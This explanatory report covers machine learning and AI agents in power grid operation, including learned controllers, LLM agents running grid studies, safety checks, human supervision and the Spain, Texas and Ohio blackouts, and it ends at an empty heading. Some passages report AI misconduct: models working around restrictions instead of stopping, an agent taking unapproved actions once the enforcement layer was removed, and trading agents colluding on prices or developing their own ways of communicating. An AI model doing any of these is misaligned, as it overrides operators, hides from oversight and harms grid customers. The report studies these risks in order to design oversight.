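In the last seconds before Spain's blackout, control room operators were too slow to act, and automatic equipment followed fixed settings that pushed the voltage higher. Machine learning software, which derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, might do better than either. In principle, it could react within a fraction of a second and still take the whole grid into account.

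Grid operators can use machine learning in three ways, which leave very different roles for people. A prediction model estimates a quantity, such as tomorrow's demand, and a person or another program decides how to respond. A learned controller chooses the action, such as which switch to open. An AI agent, built on a language model, plans steps and uses software tools to carry them out. For example, it might study a planned outage and propose a switching sequence.

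### What is in service in late 2026

| Use | Typical task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecast demand, rank equipment for maintenance | In service |
| Learned controller | Reroute power, shed load in an emergency | Simulation |
| AI agent | Run grid studies, propose actions | Prototypes, with early tests on models of real grids |

Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted. New York regulators see risks even in current use (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The recommendations ERCOT describes for its control room operators go further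 than forecasting but are still only advice.

France's grid operator, RTE, has tested an AI agent on full-size models of its network, but not in live operation. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support control room operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

The public evidence does not establish whether any grid operator lets a machine learning system act without human confirmation. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, calls work on AI agents "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed", which is consistent with the other evidence but allows for exceptions. Exceptions are more likely among battery owners than in transmission control rooms, because battery owners' trading software can already send charging orders automatically based on a price forecast.

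A forecast can also control equipment without anyone's approval, as SA Power Networks' solar estimates do when they set customers' export limits. If a company used a learned model to make such a forecast, the model would be controlling equipment without human confirmation, even if everyone still thought of it as a forecasting tool.

### How a controller learns by trial and error

Most learned controllers for grids use reinforcement learning. The controller is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It receives the state of the grid, chooses an action and gets a number, called a reward, that measures how good the result was. Training adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

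The controller learns in a simulator because practicing on a real grid could cause thousands of blackouts. Designers must specify four things, shown here for two tasks.

| | Rerouting by substation switching | Emergency load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| State | Load on each line, plant output, demand, switch positions, planned maintenance | Recent voltage and frequency, demand still connected at each substation |
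| Action | Disconnect or reconnect a line, or change how equipment connects inside a substation | Disconnect a share of demand at chosen substations, or wait |
| Reward | Points for each step the grid survives, less penalties for overloads and costs | Penalties for abnormal voltage or frequency and for each megawatt cut off |
| Simulator | Steady power flows, typically recalculated every five minutes | Changing voltages and machine speeds, recalculated many times a second |

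The controller tries to maximise the total reward over time, not just the next one:

total = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ is the reward for the next, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With *γ* at 0.99 and five-minute steps, a blackout 100 steps ahead (a little over eight hours) counts 37% as much as one now.

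The rerouting column follows *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of 39 test tasks that researchers built with staff from the French, British and German grid operators. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms for survival, line loading and cost. The people who choose the weights decide how much risk the controller takes to save money.

### Rerouting power by switching inside substations

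Equipment in a substation connects to busbars, metal bars that join the lines, generators and customers attached to them. Many substations have two busbars, and switching equipment from one to the other changes the paths power can take.

Suppose two lines supply a substation that serves two districts, one using 90 MW and the other 70 MW. The first line has lower impedance, so it carries 110 MW of the 160 MW total, which exceeds its limit of 100 MW, while the second carries 50 MW. A control room operator can connect the first line and the larger district to one busbar, and the second line and the smaller district to another. The lines then carry 90 MW and 70 MW, and no power plant has to change its output.

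The switching costs almost nothing, but it leaves each district with a single line. If the first line now fails, customers drawing 90 MW lose power at once. A controller whose reward depends only on present overloads would learn to switch this way every time, so designers have to include line failures in the training.

Finding a good arrangement is hard because there are so many. For a substation with two busbars, *L* lines, *G* generators and *D* connections to customers, *RL2Grid* gives the number of arrangements as:

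2^(*L* + *G* + *D* − 1) − 2^(*G* + *D*) − 1

A substation with four lines, two generators and one customer connection has 55 possible arrangements. Ten such substations allow about 250 million billion combinations, and in the larger test grids one substation alone can have more than 65,000 arrangements. Conventional optimisation software cannot search them all, so according to Marchesini and colleagues, people still choose switching actions by hand, based on what has worked before. A learned controller could suggest an arrangement that nobody has tried, and a person would have time to approve it because overloads usually build up over minutes.

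### Results on rerouting

RTE and its partners launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, in which controllers had to keep a simulated grid running. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes them as an open benchmark for applying machine learning to realistic operations. The competitions showed that learned controllers could handle such tasks, but the results are hard to compare. Marchesini and colleagues point out that each team chose its own inputs and a very limited set of actions, often without explaining why.

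Later comparisons are less favorable to learning on its own. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) tested three simple baselines: one that did nothing, one that used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a "greedy" one that tried out the available actions and took the one with the best immediate result. The greedy controller, which does no learning, consistently kept the grid safest.

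*RL2Grid* tests learning algorithms on larger grids with many more possible actions, and popular algorithms performed poorly. Performance improved drastically with two added rules based on what human operators do: leave the grid alone when nothing is wrong, and restore its normal layout when possible. This suggests that a practical controller would combine learning with hand-written rules and simulation. *Learning to Run Power Networks (2026)* takes a similar approach, using a method inspired by AlphaZero, the game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

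A good score also gives a control room operator no reason to trust a particular suggestion. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues that people must be able to audit a controller's recommendations. Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a complex one, so that someone can read the simpler model's rules. But the simpler model may behave differently from the original in unusual conditions, so putting it in charge is safer than using it only to explain the original.

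### Emergency load shedding

A learned controller could adapt load shedding to current conditions instead of following fixed thresholds. If a city's voltage stayed low after a short circuit, the controller could cut demand at the two substations where this would help most, wait a tenth of a second, and then cut more if needed.

A controller's reward determines how readily it disconnects customers. Suppose designers deduct 1 point for each megawatt it disconnects and 1,000 points for a blackout. If doing nothing carries a 5% risk of a blackout, the expected penalty is 50 points, so the controller will disconnect up to 50 MW to remove the risk. If designers raise the blackout penalty to 10,000 points, it will disconnect up to 500 MW. The right penalty depends on how much harm to some customers is acceptable to protect the rest, which no engineering calculation can determine.

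The simulator used for training matters just as much. In Spain, load shedding raised the voltage and tripped more power plants. A controller might have learned to avoid this if its simulator had included those plants' relay settings, but without them it would have learned that disconnecting customers always helps.

Load shedding is a harder case for learned control than rerouting because nobody can approve the decisions as they happen. An engineer can check a conventional scheme by reading a handful of thresholds, but can learn almost nothing from reading a neural network's weights. There is also less public evidence about learned load shedding. *RL2Grid* has 32 rerouting tasks and seven that adjust plant output, but none for emergency load shedding.

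### How an AI agent runs a grid study

An AI agent should use a power-flow program rather than calculate power flows itself, because language models can produce plausible but wrong numbers. The program calculates the voltage at each point and the flow on each line from the generation, the demand and the layout of the grid. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE connected an agent to its own power-flow program. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for linking language models to other software.

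If an engineer asks which limits the grid would break if a certain line failed, the study proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The language model receives the request with a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. RTE's main groups contain 34 tools, for tasks such as loading a network, running a power flow and testing failures.
2. The agent drafts a plan, and the engineer approves or corrects it.
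3. The model writes a short structured command that names a tool and its inputs, such as the failure test and the line's number. Ordinary software reads the command and runs the power-flow program.
4. The software returns the results. A large grid can produce far more numbers than a language model can take in at once, so the software first removes limits that are not close to a breach.
5. The model chooses another tool or writes its answer. It can also export the study as a program that the engineer can run again to check the result.

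The software has to store the network's current state between calls. Otherwise, the agent might disconnect a line in one step and test the intact grid in the next. RTE's agent has completed studies of this kind on standard test grids and on full-size models of the French network, but Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates. They want experts to validate critical actions. They also want the available tools to depend on the user's job, so that someone in daily operations cannot alter the network model that planners use.

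### How well agents perform

Agents do best on short, self-contained problems. Trashchenkov tested them on 41 kinds of task, such as calculating a short-circuit current, choosing a relay setting or scheduling a microgrid. A program recalculated each answer and gave no credit to answers that broke a physical limit. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and the coding agent Cursor both gave workable answers to all 41 newly generated problems. The problems were small, on grids with only a few connection points, and did not require the agents to operate professional grid software.

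GPT-5.5 did much worse when it had to plan a search. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 most dangerous double line failures on a small test grid. Each agent could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5 found and documented 30% of the worst 20 on average, with large differences between the eight versions of the grid. A simple script that started with pairs of heavily loaded lines found 52%, and random choice found 8%.

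The agents in *PowerAgentBench-SS* could also adjust power plants to reduce the danger, but none of the language models tried to. One smaller model found some severe failures but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. A control room operator who received no report might wrongly conclude that the agent had found nothing.

AI agents could not complete longer grid studies in a test by Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), reported in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*. The researchers built a typical agent and gave it tasks at six levels of difficulty, on grids of 100 to 100,000 connection points. It solved only the two easiest levels, and only on grids of up to 1,000 points. The third level required testing single failures near a new customer. The version using an OpenAI model used up to 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) trying to work out what counted as a failure,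 and never ran a test.

Much of the trouble came from the software around the model. On the easiest task, the version using a DeepSeek model left out part of the new customer's demand in half its attempts. It corrected the mistake and tried again, but the software treated the new request as a repeat and returned the old, wrong result. The agent failed on the largest grids because the program copied the entire network for every test. Tsybina and colleagues have since fixed some of these problems, and the agent can now complete the two easiest levels on a grid with 10,000 points.

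AI agents are also weak at finding the right records. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) created synthetic data for 761 pieces of equipment in *PowerBench*, with two years of hourly readings and almost 25,000 inspection reports and other documents. Agents had to combine these records to answer 300 questions, such as which of several machines had drifted furthest from normal since its last inspection. They were allowed up to 50 tool calls and five minutes per question, and the best model scored 74.2%.

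Developers have released stronger models since some of these tests, so the scores may understate what agents can do now, but a better model alone would not fix a faulty cache or supply a missing tool. For now, agents look more useful for preparing outage plans, where an engineer can check the work, than for emergencies. Some of the failed DeepSeek attempts took more than five minutes, far longer than the final voltage rise in Spain.

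### Why extreme weather is the hard test

Machine learning works best in conditions that resemble its training data, and severe storms are rare. A grid measured every five minutes for twenty years produces about 2.1 million readings, and a four-day freeze accounts for 1,152 of them, or 0.05%. A controller that made the wrong choice at every reading during the freeze could still be right more than 99.9% of the time over the twenty years.

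A system's average score is a poor guide to how it will cope with a storm. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative AI, which includes language models, has a structural weakness here, because its training rewards typical answers while the greatest harm comes from rare conditions in which several things go wrong together. In Winter Storm Uri, the same cold raised demand, froze power plants and cut their gas supply. A model that had learned about each problem separately would underestimate the chance of all three happening at once.

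Simulated storms can fill gaps in training data, but only with failures that someone thought to include. *RL2Grid* represents unforeseen events such as bad weather with an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random. Failures in real storms are clustered, as when ice breaks many neighbouring lines within hours. Before the 2016 blackout in South Australia, the grid operator's models omitted the limit on how many voltage dips the wind turbines would tolerate. A controller could have trained on millions of storms in those models without encountering the loss of wind power that this limit caused.

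As with FLISR, the records that a controller or agent relies on become less accurate as a storm spreads. A learned controller will not necessarily detect that a reading is out of date, and an agent can carry out a study correctly but base it on the grid as it was before the damage. *PowerBench* does not test for this, because it generates all its records from one consistent set of facts. After an ice storm, an agent would also have to work out which of two conflicting records was wrong.

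Control room operators face the same bad data as automated systems, but they can phone a crew to check it. Designers could give an agent a way to request such a check, and could train a controller to hand over to an operator when readings conflict. Both measures would add work for staff at their busiest time.

### Safety checks and what they assume

A safety check is a separate program that tests a proposed action against the grid's physical limits before it is carried out. Several designs exist, but few AI agents use the more rigorous ones. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed power grids and three other fields in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. In all four, they found little formal verification or live monitoring, and no safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions.

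| Safety check | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest permitted action | The action meets every limit on a list | The limits and grid model are right, and a permitted action exists |
| Backup controller | The grid stays where a simple controller can rescue it | The backup takes over in time, and the disturbance is no worse than planned for |
| Formal verification | A neural network has a stated property for every input in a stated range | Real inputs stay within the range, and the property is the one that matters |
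| Simulated copy of the grid | No approved action breaks a limit in the simulation | The copy matches the grid, and no command can bypass the check |

#### Choosing the nearest permitted action

This check replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest action that respects the limits. It solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to *g*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0

Here *u*₀ is the proposed action, *u* is the action the check sends instead, and *x* is the state of the grid. The function *g* represents the limits, and a positive value means a breach. The first expression is the squared distance between the two actions.

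Suppose a controller selects 80 MW from plant A and 20 MW from plant B to cover a 100 MW shortage, but the line from plant A can carry only 50 MW more. The check has to keep the total at 100 MW and plant A at or below 50 MW, so the nearest permitted action is 50 MW from each plant. If plant B could supply only 40 MW, no permitted action would cover the shortage, and the check would have to refer the problem to a person or trigger load shedding.

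The calculation is fast and reliable when the limits are simple sums, as here. Voltage and reactive power follow curved relationships, so the software may miss the nearest permitted action or fail to find any, even when one exists. A switch can only be open or closed, so for switching decisions the check has to work through a list of alternatives. The check also covers only the limits that designers gave it, and an action that meets them all now may leave no good options an hour later.

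#### Handing over to a simple backup

A learned controller, such as a neural network, can run the grid in normal conditions while a monitor checks whether the grid is approaching the edge of a region that engineers have shown to be safe. If it is, a simple controller takes over. For a battery, this backup might be a fixed rule that raises output in proportion to the fall in frequency. Engineers then need to prove only that the backup works.

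Deciding when to switch to the backup is difficult. If frequency is falling at 0.625 Hz per second and the backup needs 0.2 seconds to act, frequency drops another 0.125 Hz in the meantime, so the monitor has to switch at least that far above the level it is protecting. At 3 Hz per second, the margin would have to be 0.6 Hz. A threshold that is safe for an ordinary fault can therefore be far too low when a storm splits the grid.

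People can be the backup for slower decisions. Dai and colleagues recommend that each warning signal have a planned response and a named person responsible for it. Otherwise, a control room operator may have to take over a grid in trouble without knowing what the software has been doing.

#### Proving properties of a neural network

Testing covers only the cases that someone tries, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a range. Take a controller with a single artificial neuron that sheds this much load:

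load shed in MW = max(0, 2,000 × (0.95 − *v*))

Here *v* is the voltage as a share of normal. For every *v* from 0.95 to 1.05, the expression in the inner brackets is zero or negative, which proves that the controller will never cut customers off in this range.

Useful networks combine thousands of such neurons. Each can be on or off (the one above is off at normal voltage), and in the worst case a verifier has to consider every combination. Thirty neurons have more than a billion combinations. Verifiers save time by calculating rough bounds instead, but these can be too loose to prove a property that is true. Verification therefore suits small controllers much better than language models.

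The proof also covers only the neural network. If a faulty sensor reports 0.90 when the voltage is normal, the controller above will shed 100 MW, as designed. To prove that the grid stays safe, engineers have to include a model of the grid, so the proof again depends on whether that model is right.

#### Trying the action on a simulated copy

A program can also test the proposed action on a simulated copy of the grid. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built such a check for AI agents. It rejects an action if the copy shows an overloaded line, a part of the grid cut off from the rest, a generator beyond its limits or too much load shedding. When it rejects an action, it leaves the grid as it is, lists the limits the action would have broken and refers the matter to a person or another approved controller.

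In 500 trials on a small test grid, a random generator that stood in for a language model proposed 421 unsafe actions, and a safety check blocked them all. Rafy notes that this shows only that the check works as written, because the study used the check's own grid model to decide which actions were unsafe. When the true demand at each point differed from the measurement by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the lines' true capacity was 20% below the recorded value, it accepted 30%.

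The second error is realistic in a heatwave, because hot, still air cools a line less and lowers the current it can safely carry. The check also uses a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage, so it could not have detected the danger in Spain. A more detailed simulation would help, but it would take longer to run and require more data to be kept up to date. A check also gives little independent protection if it relies on the same faulty data as the agent.

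Checks can also contain mistakes. In one of Trashchenkov's tests, all three agents located a fault correctly, but the marking program rejected their answers because its model of the sensors contained an error. The program's built-in tests had missed the error because they used the same code. Engineers who write a safety check should have someone else test it with a separate model.

#### Controlling what an agent may do

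An action can stay within every physical limit without being authorised. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, address this with a layer of ordinary software between a language model and a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. The layer runs only tools on an approved list and limits the number of steps. A control room operator must approve any action that would change anything, and each approval is valid once, for that action with those exact inputs. The layer also fills in every number in the answer from the simulation results, so the model cannot invent one.

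These rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models, and enforcing them took at most 16 milliseconds per request. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer that enforces them, the main model carried out every action that should have needed approval, in all 45 runs. The rules do not ensure that the agent's work is correct. With the layer in place, the main model completed 93.7% of its tasks, and an operator could still approve a bad proposal.

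Evidence from beyond grid research also supports enforcing limits outside the model, not just writing them into its instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### When several AI systems act at once

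Most tests involve one agent or controller, but a real grid could have many, owned by different companies. Actions that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. Suppose a line can carry another 50 MW, and two agents each propose an action that would add 30 MW. A safety check that tests each action against the same snapshot of the grid will approve both, and the two actions together will overload the line by 10 MW. *TwinGridShield*'s tests would not reveal this problem, because they examine one action at a time.

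Agents can also work against each other. One agent might reduce the load on a line by sending power into a neighbouring area, and that area's agent might send it back. The inverters in South Australia repeatedly reversed each other's corrections in a similar way.

AI agents can also interact through markets. Besides the herding described earlier, the smart-grid scenario by Darius and colleagues includes tacit collusion, in which trading agents learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two agents each control 100 MW of batteries, and the grid needs 180 MW from them at $60 per megawatt-hour. If they share the demand equally, each earns $5,400 an hour. If each offers only 80 MW, the grid operator has to start an expensive plant for the last 20 MW, and the market pays every supplier that plant's price, say $300 per megawatt-hour. Each agent then supplies less but earns $24,000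 an hour. In a cold spell, the grid could badly need the power they hold back.

The scenario also covers unpredictable market swings and agents that develop their own ways of communicating, which would make the agents harder for people to monitor. Darius and colleagues built these cases from existing research, not from observations of a grid, so the cases show what could happen but not how likely it is.

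Physical conflicts are easier to prevent than market ones. If all agents send their actions through one check that updates its copy of the grid after each approval, the check will reject the second 30 MW in the example above. This is practical within one control centre but much harder when the agents belong to neighbouring grid operators and thousands of battery owners.

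## Human operators as supervisors of automatic systems

When a safety check finds no permitted action, or FLISR software predicts an overload, the problem goes to a control room operator. This helps only if the operator can change the outcome, which requires enough time, some information that does not come from the software being supervised, and the authority and equipment to act. Without these, the operator's approval may not make the grid any safer.

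### Time available and time needed

An operator has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Supervision in real time can work only if:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until the failure is unstoppable

| Event | Time available | Could operators respond? |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | Under 10 seconds from the first loss of wind power to separation | No |
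| Spain, 2025 | About 80 seconds from the first fall in renewable output to the loss of the lines to France | No, manual reactor switching was too slow |
| Texas, 2021 | Nine minutes | Yes, with a prepared response |
| Ohio, 2003 | About an hour from the first critical line failure to the cascade | In principle, but their alarms had failed |

Published timings of grid operators are scarce. The closest equivalent here is *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which describes how an engineer with control room experience dealt with a series of grid problems in a simulated control room at a US national laboratory. The engineer took roughly ten minutes per trial to find the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out. A heart monitor indicated that the engineer's mental effort rose between the third and fifth minutes.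 Because the study had only one participant, ten minutes is a rough guide rather than an average for the profession.

Faster software shortens only part of the operator's response time. In a simulation, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) produced switching recommendations in less than a second and left the final decision to the operator. If the ten minutes consist of one minute to notice, four to understand, two to decide and three to act, an instant recommendation saves at most two minutes, and less if the operator has to check it.

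Slow remedies also leave operators less time to decide. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) gives the example of an operator who starts work at 7:00 and sees that an incident could happen at about 8:30. Only one preventive action is available, and despite the hour and a half of warning, the operator has just a couple of minutes to decide on it.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to a complete blackout early on 15 February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. Load shedding began at about 1:20 am, according to the official incident log reproduced in Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021). Power plants kept failing, and at about 1:51 am the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. In Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021), ERCOT's chief executive said the grid could spend only nine minutes below that level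 before a statewide blackout was imminent. After nine minutes, relays would have started to disconnect more power plants to protect their turbines.

The operators had already ordered 2,000 MW of load shedding. They now ordered another 3,000 MW, then 3,500 MW, then 2,000 MW, bringing the total to 10,500 MW. *2021 Cold Weather*, a NERC presentation by Coleman, gives the lowest frequency as 59.3 Hz. The frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after a little over four minutes.

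The first stage of automatic load shedding in Texas starts at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency stopped falling just above that. Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, power plants could stay connected for only a limited time, but no relay would cut demand, so operators had to do it.

ERCOT's operators could act within minutes because they had little left to notice or work out. The emergency was half an hour old, a single number on the display showed how serious it was, and shedding load was the only effective response left. The operators told the transmission companies how much to shed. Each company had a fixed share and its own list of circuits, so ERCOT's staff did not have to choose which streets to cut off.

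The lists had flaws that nobody could correct in four minutes. FERC and NERC later found that most of the gas production and processing sites they surveyed were not protected from load shedding, so some of the power cuts reduced the fuel supply to power plants. Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW, and the orders lasted 70.5 hours. Some customers had no power for as long as four days during the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history, according to the federal report quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

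According to the incident log, a control centre in Travis County, around Austin, completely lost its ability to monitor or control its equipment from 4:00 to 6:34 pm that day, in the middle of the emergency. No customers lost power as a result.

### Ohio, August 2003

The operators in Ohio had far more time in 2003, but they did not know that they needed it. FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the transmission network around Cleveland and Akron. Its control room relied on software that sounded an alarm whenever a line tripped or a reading passed a limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed what happened on 14 August:

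1. **2:14 pm.** The alarm software stalled while processing an event. The screens still showed the network, but new alarms stopped appearing, and nothing on the screens indicated this.
2. **2:32 pm.** A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm to match the report.
3. **2:41 and 2:54 pm.** The server running the alarm software failed, followed by its backup. An automatic message alerted the company's computer staff, but nobody alerted the operators.
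4. **3:05 to 3:41 pm.** Three 345 kV lines sagged into trees and tripped, at 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings. During this time the computer staff restarted the server and saw that its programs were running. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and none were.
5. **About 3:42 pm.** The operators and computer staff finally discussed the failure. They decided against a full restart because it would have left the operators without their main system while the grid was in a precarious state.
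6. **4:06 pm.** Another 345 kV line tripped on overload, and within about seven minutes the cascade had blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

The task force concluded that shedding about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of these lines tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this. An hour passed between the first tree contact and the cascade, twice as long as NERC's rules then allowed for restoring the N-1 margin.

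Staff at MISO, which oversaw reliability across the region, should also have caught the problem. They had software that tested the grid against possible failures, but an analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a data error and forgotten to turn them back on. More data problems followed, and the software was not fully working again until 4:04 pm, two minutes before the cascade.

A quiet alarm screen normally means that nothing is wrong, and FirstEnergy's operators read it that way even when callers described trouble. A utility can guard against this mistake by sending a test alarm through the whole system every minute and having a separate device alert the operators if one fails to arrive. Checking that the server is running is not enough, because in Ohio the alarms still did not work after the server was restarted.

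### Too many alarms

A storm can send operators more alarms than they can keep up with. One broken line can set off alarms for the fault, the relay, the breakers, the low voltage and the overload on a neighbouring line. ISA-18.2, an alarm standard for the process industries, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. If 20 lines trip and each sets off 15 alarms, an operator who spends ten seconds on each of the 300 alarms needs 50 minutes to read them.

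Software can help by grouping the 15 messages under the fault that caused them. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) also proposes using generative AI to match alarms with possible actions. But if a filter wrongly treats an alarm as a repeat, it hides the alarm and leaves the operator uninformed, much as FirstEnergy's staff were. Operators should therefore still be able to open the full list, and high-priority alarms should bypass the filter.

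### Bainbridge's argument

Better automation does not necessarily make the supervisor's job easier, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to operators, including the most unusual failures. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept operators' skills in practice. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster or can weigh more factors, a person cannot check those decisions properly in real time. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

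If a grid has one serious emergency every ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew would face one every 50 years on average. Most operators would therefore retire without having handled one.

*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) used interviews and questionnaires to study control rooms, focusing on transmission operators. Volatile supply has moved operators' work from monitoring towards action, but operators and other specialists expect automation to make it more passive again. Nordic grid operators, for example, used to call up one type of reserve mainly by telephone and are now automating those calls. Svensson concludes that staff need recurrent training to keep up manual operation, and new skills in understanding algorithms and tracing software faults. The findings are based on what people experience and expect, so they do not show how quickly skills fade.

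### Over-reliance and distrust

People can trust software too much or too little. Those who trust it too much may miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or follow bad advice despite contrary evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors among students doing a simulated flying task with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Grid operators have far more training, so the size of the effect may be different for them, but the alarm failure in Ohio fits the first type of error.

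By contrast, the engineer in the study by Wenskovitch and colleagues often disregarded the advice of a neural network that recommended remedies. He worked through six scenarios, each with and without the network, and was slightly faster without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. His average ratings for the components of trust in the network were between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5.

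The operator had good reasons to distrust the tool. It identified equipment by number, while operators use substation names, so he had to translate each suggestion, and some of its remedies departed from normal operating practice. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that better explanations may not be enough to build trust unless the system also performs better. The tool was an early prototype, so the result is weak evidence about current software.

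### GridOptions in the Netherlands

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has put advisory software into a working control room. Its GridOptions tool suggests how to relieve overloaded lines by changing connections inside substations. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in part of the 110 kV network. TenneT calls the tool AI-based, but this version uses systematic search and optimisation, with machine learning only a possible way to speed it up. Its use is therefore consistent with the finding that learned controllers are still confined to simulation.

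Operators use the tool in the evening, when they check the next day's grid. The screen lists several strategies, each a schedule of switch positions for the day. For every hour, the operator can compare the highest line loading, both with the grid intact and after a single failure, and the number of substations to switch. Yellow and red mark the hours that exceed a warning level. The operator can then open a strategy to see individual lines and the exact switching steps, which the tool cannot carry out itself.

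Viebahn and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, report that relatively simple strategies often reduced the loading on congested lines by 10–20%. Software can also find options that experienced operators miss. *Power Grid Topology Control* cites a 2016 study of PJM's network in which optimised switching did better than solutions based on operators' knowledge and earlier studies.

Giving TenneT's operators new strategies every day proved impractical, because the full calculation could keep them waiting and they had to understand each unfamiliar strategy before using it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist and planned to update it about once a month, after going through the new strategies with them. This let operators do the hardest part of the judgement in advance, without time pressure.

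In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Three also did freer tasks and rated the workload and ease of use.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks | 90 | 8 |
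| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Ease of use | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Everyone finished the tasks, four of them without any problems. As a group, the operators were neutral about relying on AI and positive about its potential, but they differed over how much explanation they wanted. The scores for workload and ease of use are weak evidence because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results on the tasks.

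The test also included no poor recommendations, so it shows that operators can use the screen but not whether they would catch a mistake. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the switching steps because they already knew the steps. This is efficient when the strategy is sound, but it could lead them to miss an error.

### How operators check what software shows them

TenneT's operators put much of their effort into comparing sources of information. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight of them during two half-shifts and followed one overload from start to finish. A line's loading rose to 110%. The senior operator opened the forecast, which showed no such problem, and began to prepare a backup plan. An alarm sounded at 120%. He used a simulation to test two ways of rerouting the power, and neither was enough.

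Paying power plants to change their output would have taken too long, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload, but the section no longer met the N-1 rule. He then arranged for two producers to cut their output as a lasting fix. While he waited, he found that the cause was a plant that had declared no production but was generating 70 MW.

The software supplied readings and ran calculations, but the operator had to find the mismatch himself. Koster found that forecasts were updated only every one to three hours and did not show why a problem was expected. GridOptions relies on the same forecasting software, so the undeclared 70 MW could have made its advice wrong too. In that case, an operator who checked the advice only against the forecast would have missed the error, because the two would have agreed.

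### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include TenneT and France's RTE, aims to create a two-way exchange between operators and software. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic control, and considers full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full AI control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, sets out the project's approach. One idea is to give operators evidence for and against several options, so that they have to weigh the options and cannot simply click "accept". Another is to show operators patterns in their past decisions to help them spot their biases.

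Most of the public results so far are tools and test plans. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. It gives no results from trials with working operators. AI4REALNET (2026) planned to combine the software components on a computer at RTE in April 2026. The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, has since become open source, according to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, so other grid operators can test it.

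### Approval in real time or oversight by design

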